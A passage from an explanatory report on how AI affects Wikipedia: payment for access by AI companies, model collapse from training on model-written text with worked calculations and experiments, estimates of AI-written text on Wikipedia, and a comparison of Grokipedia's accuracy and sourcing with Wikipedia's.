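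Selling access could also affect volunteers' motivation, as the protest deletions on Stack Overflow suggest. Wikipedia's editors may react less strongly because a non-profit receives the money. Nobody appears to have measured whether the January announcement changed how much they edit.

### What AI companies should give back

The Foundation mainly argues that heavy users should pay for the service they need, so that donors don't subsidise them. This is easy to defend while free dumps remain available. Compulsory payment for crawling would be more restrictive, and The Verge's *The Creative Commons says pay-to-crawl shouldn't be a website's default setting* reports that Creative Commons has "significant reservations" about it. The organisation fears that such systems could give a few companies power over how people experience the web. A compulsory fee for crawling Wikipedia would also be hardest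 on academics and developers of open models.

Others put more weight on credit. Creative Commons' *CC Signals* (December 2025) described a system that would let creators say how they wanted AI developers to use their work, with recognition and reciprocity among its aims. By April 2026 the organisation had decided to go beyond stating preferences, because AI developers could easily ignore them. A legal duty to credit retrieved text would be harder to ignore, but its value to Wikipedia would depend on readers following the links. Google's AI Overviews already link to websites, yet they appear to have reduced visits to Wikipedia.

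AI companies' money could instead go to the communities that edit Wikipedia. Grants already support national associations. Wikimedia Australia's *2026 AGM/Treasurer's Report* (2026) shows that two Wikimedia Community Fund grants supplied about 95% of its income in 2025–26. Larger grants could pay for access to books and journals, or for fluent speakers to review machine translations. Such targeted spending would achieve more than $14 per editor, though anyone who paid for reviewing would need to watch for signs that payment was crowding out volunteer work.

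A final view is that Wikipedia exists to be freely reused, whether or not the user gives anything back. The Foundation's guiding principles support the right to copy the whole site and run it elsewhere "regardless of motivation or purpose". HaeB argues that this right protects editors from the Foundation, and that their ability to leave with a full copy is probably a major reason Wikipedia carries no advertising.

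In its draft 2026–27 plan, the Wikimedia Foundation accepts that Wikipedia has largely become the "essential infrastructure" it set out to be, but doubts that this is sufficient, partly because the most active administrators are not being replaced fast enough. Under HaeB's argument, the Foundation could still limit crawlers that overload the servers, but it would have to offer complete copies, including the images, to anyone who wants them.

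## Training models on text that models wrote

Wikipedia's licence lets anyone rewrite its articles with a language model and publish the result. Developers collect such text from the web, or generate it themselves, and train new models on it. Over several generations of models, this may cause a loss of rare content and variety, called model collapse. Experiments have produced collapse, but it depends heavily on whether developers keep the original human text in the training data.

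### A calculation with a bell curve

The simplest version of the problem replaces the language model with a normal distribution, or bell curve, which has only a mean and a variance (a measure of spread). It starts with n real measurements and repeats three steps:

1. Fit a normal distribution to the measurements by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the data most probable.
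2. Draw n new measurements from the fitted distribution.
3. Discard the old measurements and return to step 1 with the new ones.

The fitted variance is the average squared distance of the measurements from their own average. That average sits slightly closer to the sample than the true mean does, so the fitted variance tends to be a little too small. If the true variance is σ², then:

E(fitted variance) = (1 − 1/n) σ²

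Each round starts from the previous fit, so the expected variance after t rounds is (1 − 1/n)ᵗ σ². With n = 100, it shrinks by 1% a round, leaving about 37% after 100 rounds. A typical run ends lower, at about 13%, because a few unusually wide runs raise the average. If the process continues indefinitely, the variance goes to zero and every sample is the same point, as *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) notes in its summary of earlier work. Larger samples slow the loss, and with n = 10,000, the expected variance falls by only about 1% in 100 rounds.

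### Why rare facts disappear first

When a bell curve narrows, its extreme values disappear first. At the start, about one measurement in 370 is more than three standard deviations from the mean. Once the variance has fallen to 37% of its original value, only about one in 1.4 million is that far from the mean, assuming the mean has not moved.

Rare facts can disappear by chance when models are trained on text that other models wrote. Suppose one document in a million gives the founding date of a certain town, and a model trained on those documents reproduces each fact at the same average rate. A developer then builds the next corpus from a million documents of the model's output. On average, one of them will contain the date, but by chance there may be two, or none. If there are none, no later model can learn the date from this data. For a fact that appears in k of the original documents,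 the probability that none of the new ones contains it is about e⁻ᵏ.

| Documents that contain the fact | Chance of losing it in 1 round | Chance of losing it within 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 84% |
| 10 | 0.005% | 18% |
| 100 | almost none | almost none |

Real models would probably lose rarely mentioned facts faster, because they recall them less reliably than common ones and the software that generates text often favours likely words.

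### The experiments of 2024

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) showed the effect in a language model. The researchers further trained a small Meta model, with 125 million parameters, on WikiText-2, a collection of highly rated Wikipedia articles. The model then wrote a continuation for every passage in the collection, and the team trained the next model on those continuations. By the ninth generation, a prompt about building medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell only slightly.

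Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that developers don't delete their old data. They trained small language models on short children's stories and found that the models got steadily worse when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original stories and other earlier data. They also proved a version of this for linear regression, where the error grows in proportion to the number of generations if data is replaced, but never exceeds about 1.64 times its first-generation value if data accumulates.

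The bell curve gives a similar result. If every round adds 100 new samples to all the earlier ones, the expected variance after t rounds is:

(1 − 1/n)(1 − 1/4n)(1 − 1/9n) … (1 − 1/t²n) σ²

The factors approach 1 so quickly that the variance never falls below 98% of its original value when n = 100. The next table compares this with two other ways of choosing the data.

| Data used in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds |
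|---|---|
| 100 new synthetic samples | 37% |
| 90 new synthetic samples and 10 new real ones | 95% |
| All earlier samples, plus 100 new synthetic ones | 98% |

In the last row, real samples make up 1% of the data by the end, so the original text can become a small share of a corpus without the models collapsing.

### Later refinements

Keeping everything makes the data in the last row grow a hundredfold. In *Collapse or Thrive?*, Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested a compromise in which each model trains on a fixed-size sample from the growing pool, and found that models still got worse, but gradually. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses the second row's approach for image-generating diffusion models. It assumes that nobody has labelled which samples are real, which is closer to what developers face when they crawl the web.

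Developers can also change how they train models. *ForTIFAI* (2025) gives less weight to tokens that a model already predicts with high confidence, so that training does not keep reinforcing the most common patterns. In tests with versions of Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3, this reduced collapse on measures of mathematics, logic and factual recall.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that recovery is nearly impossible once a model has collapsed. This applies to developers who have only the model's output left, since a developer who kept a Wikipedia dump from 2023 could train a new model on it.

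However, an old dump contains nothing about newer subjects, such as a town council elected in 2026 or a software library released that year. Someone has to write original text about them. If few volunteers do, facts about these subjects start out rare, and rare facts are the easiest to lose when models train on text that models wrote.

### The measured share of Wikipedia

Wikipedia's editors removed or rejected much AI-written text, but some remains. *Wikipedia in the Era of LLMs* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimated that language models had affected about 1% of the text in some subject categories.

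They compared snapshots of articles from 1 January of each year between 2018 and 2025, in eight fields such as chemistry, philosophy and sport. To learn which words models favour or avoid, they had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini revise featured articles and recorded how often each word appeared before and after. If revision makes a word 50% more common, and the word becomes 0.5% more common on Wikipedia, that suggests models have revised about 1% of the text. The team combined many words into one estimate:

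η = Σ (f − f*) f* r / Σ (f* r)²

Here f is a word's current frequency, f* is its average frequency in 2018–2020, r is the proportional change in its frequency when GPT-4o-mini revises the text, and η is the estimated share of text that models have affected. The researchers then subtracted the trend already under way before ChatGPT.

The result depends on which words the formula uses. One set of 115 words included "players", "killed" and "because", whose frequency can also change when editors cover different subjects. People may also have adopted some of the words chatbots favour.

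### Simulated effects on translation and retrieval

Huang and colleagues also simulated what might happen if models affected far more of Wikipedia. In these simulations, a model rewrote or translated all of the relevant text rather than 1% of it.

The first simulation used a test, built from Wikipedia sentences, that scores a translation system by how closely its output matches a reference translation. The researchers replaced the references in 11 languages with GPT-4o-mini's translations, and most scores rose, probably because machine translations are worded more like one another than like human translations. In French, the score of a Facebook system rose from 87.0 to 96.8, overtaking that of a system from a Helsinki research group, which rose only from 88.4 to 89.4.

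The direction of this result is more reliable than its size. The original scores are far above what such systems normally achieve, and a third system's French score fell. The paper's text and table are also inconsistent about that system's German scores.

The second simulation tested retrieval with articles from Wikinews, a sister site of Wikipedia. After models revised the articles, GPT-4o-mini answered multiple-choice questions using either three retrieved passages or the whole article. The figures below combine results for 1,857 questions about news from 2020 to 2024.

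| Version of the articles | Correct with three passages | Correct with the whole article |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.6% | 95.9% |
| Revised by GPT-4o-mini | 87.0% | 95.5% |
| Revised by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 81.7% | 88.0% |
| Revised by Gemini 3 Pro | 84.5% | 93.2% |

Without any article, the model got 74.9% right. Revision by GPT-4o-mini made almost no difference, and the newer Gemini model did less damage than the older one. The loss therefore depends on which model rewrites the articles, and may shrink as models improve.

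A revised article can lead a model to a wrong answer even if none of its sentences are false. In one example, the original article reported that President Macron of France had questioned how Ukrainians were supposed to protect Kharkiv. The revision merged his remark with a British position, and the answering model then chose the United Kingdom instead of France.

If the effect grows in proportion to the amount of revised text, the largest fall in retrieval scores, 4.9 points, would shrink to about 0.05 points when models have revised 1% of articles. Huang and colleagues did not train any models on the revised text, so their results don't show how it would affect a pretraining corpus.

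### Deliberate training on synthetic text

Developers already train on large amounts of model-written text. Soofi S, for example, was trained on more model-written English text based on Wikipedia and Wikibooks than on English Wikipedia itself. Developers' models have improved with this practice in place, which suggests that model-written text is not harmful in itself.

Controlled experiments also show a benefit. In *Rephrasing the Web*, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite messy web pages in several styles, including one that imitated Wikipedia. Small models trained on both the original pages and the rewrites learned about three times as fast as models trained on the original pages alone.

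Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than a thousand models for *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*. With large amounts of data, models trained on one-third model-rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same performance five to ten times as fast as models trained on web text alone. Training only on rewritten text gave no such advantage. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from scratch led to worse results, and mixtures containing them showed some of the signs that theories of model collapse predict.

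The difference between rewriting and composing is consistent with the calculation about rare facts. When a developer has a model rewrite every article, the town's founding date may survive in each new version, but if the developer lets the model choose the subjects of a million articles, most will be about well-known ones.

### Checked text and unmarked errors

Developers can also check synthetic text before they use it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions to programming problems and 50 are wrong. Running the code catches 45 of the wrong ones but also rejects 95 good ones. Of the 860 solutions left, five are wrong, so the error rate falls from 5% to 0.6%. The developer also knows which text is synthetic, and can give it less weight or remove it if a model trained on it performs badly.

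When a Wikipedia article contains an AI-written error, nobody has labelled the text as AI-written, and developers tend to filter Wikipedia less because they trust it. Developers may also repeat the article in training and have models expand it, so a model could be trained on a wrong founding date far more often than if the same mistake were on an ordinary web page.

Software also can't check the date the way it can test a program by running it. A developer could ask another model to verify the date, but that model may have learned it from the same article or may retrieve the article as evidence. An editor could settle the question with a local history book, but there may no longer be an editor watching the page.

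This problem can arise in a single generation of training, because a model can learn a wrong date from one data dump. Human errors spread the same way, so the harm from AI-written text depends on whether it adds more errors than volunteers can find.

### Grokipedia

Grokipedia is an encyclopedia written by Grok, the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI. It opened on 27 October 2025 with 885,279 articles. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides whether to make them. Grokipedia therefore shows what an encyclopedia looks like when a model does most of the work that volunteers usually do. We can't use it to test model collapse directly, because nobody outside xAI knows whether later versions of Grok have trained on it.

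Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) give the fullest comparison of Grokipedia with Wikipedia in *What did Elon change?* They copied 99.8% of Grokipedia within days of its launch and matched its articles to Wikipedia's by title. Triedman was also a part-time contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, though he did this work independently.

About 56% of the articles carried a notice that Grokipedia had adapted them from Wikipedia. The researchers divided the articles into short passages and used software to score how similar each was in meaning to the corresponding Wikipedia text, with 1 being a perfect match. The average was 0.90 for articles with the notice and 0.77 for those without. Some articles without the notice still contained exact copies of Wikipedia text. One, on an Indian power station, repeated Wikipedia's mistake "Commissioned on 1996".

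Grok began with the work of Wikipedia's volunteers and rewrote their best articles most heavily, along with biographies and articles on politics and history. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) reports that later versions appeared to rely less on Wikipedia's wording.

Grokipedia cited almost twice as many sources as Wikipedia, but its sources were worse on average. The table uses the ratings in Wikipedia's Perennial Sources list.

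| | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |

This comparison favors Wikipedia because its own editors made the list. Most sources on both sites also have no rating. But a separate set of scores, based on ratings by outside experts, gave a similar result. The last row partly reflects the length of Grokipedia's articles, since an article with more citations has more chances to include a bad one.

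Triedman and Mantzarlis also found 1,050 citations, about one in 40,000, to conversations between Grok and users of X, Musk's social network. In one, a user asked for "dirt" on the Belgian politician Guy Verhofstadt. Grok's answer included a warning that some of the material was speculative, but a claim from that answer appeared near the top of Verhofstadt's Grokipedia article. The model's output became a source for more of its output without retraining.

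### Errors and a five-month freeze

The fact-checking site PolitiFact reviewed some Grokipedia articles and found that material that was not in the Wikipedia versions was often unsupported, unsourced or misleading. PolitiFact's founder, Bill Adair, later checked both sites' articles about himself. Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, counted 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article, though Grok appeared to have invented only seven of them. Wikipedia's 700-word article had no errors, but Adair thought it gave trivial events more prominence than important ones and noted that it included no criticism of his work. He also credited Grok with finding obscure details that could help Wikipedia's editors. His count covers one person, but he could recognise errors that an outside reviewer might miss.

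Grokipedia has grown to about six million articles, but for much of 2026 it did not update them. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, found no accepted or rejected suggestions after late April on the 34,519 pages they examined. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found no changes to the text. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting, including requests to add SpaceX's June stock market launch.

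Grok began checking articles and processing suggestions again in late September, according to CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026). Adair still found many articles out of date in November. Readers had kept submitting corrections during the freeze but could not make the changes themselves. On Wikipedia, an editor can usually correct an article even if every automated system has stopped.

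### Grokipedia in other models' answers

Other companies' AI products use Grokipedia as a source. DiResta and Robertson cite a March 2026 analysis by Ahrefs, a company that studies search traffic, which found about 356,000 citations to Grokipedia in AI answers, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million. Columbia Journalism Review also reported that a simple question to ChatGPT could bring up information from Grokipedia.

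These citations show that the chatbots retrieved the articles, but not that they were trained on them. The count doesn't show how many of the answers were wrong, or whether the chatbots checked the claims against other sources. Even so, an error can pass from Grok to a ChatGPT user without either model changing, and an article that is no longer updated can supply outdated information for months.

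No published study appears to show how much of Grokipedia has entered other models' pretraining data. Developers can easily exclude the site by its web address, but passages that people copy to other websites are harder to exclude. Researchers could at least measure whether repeated rewriting removes rare facts. Triedman and Mantzarlis published a copy of the site from October 2025, and Grok seems to have rewritten much of the encyclopedia on 14 March 2026. Comparing that copy with the rewritten version would show whether details in rarely read articles, such as the founding dates of small towns, disappeared more often than details in popular ones.
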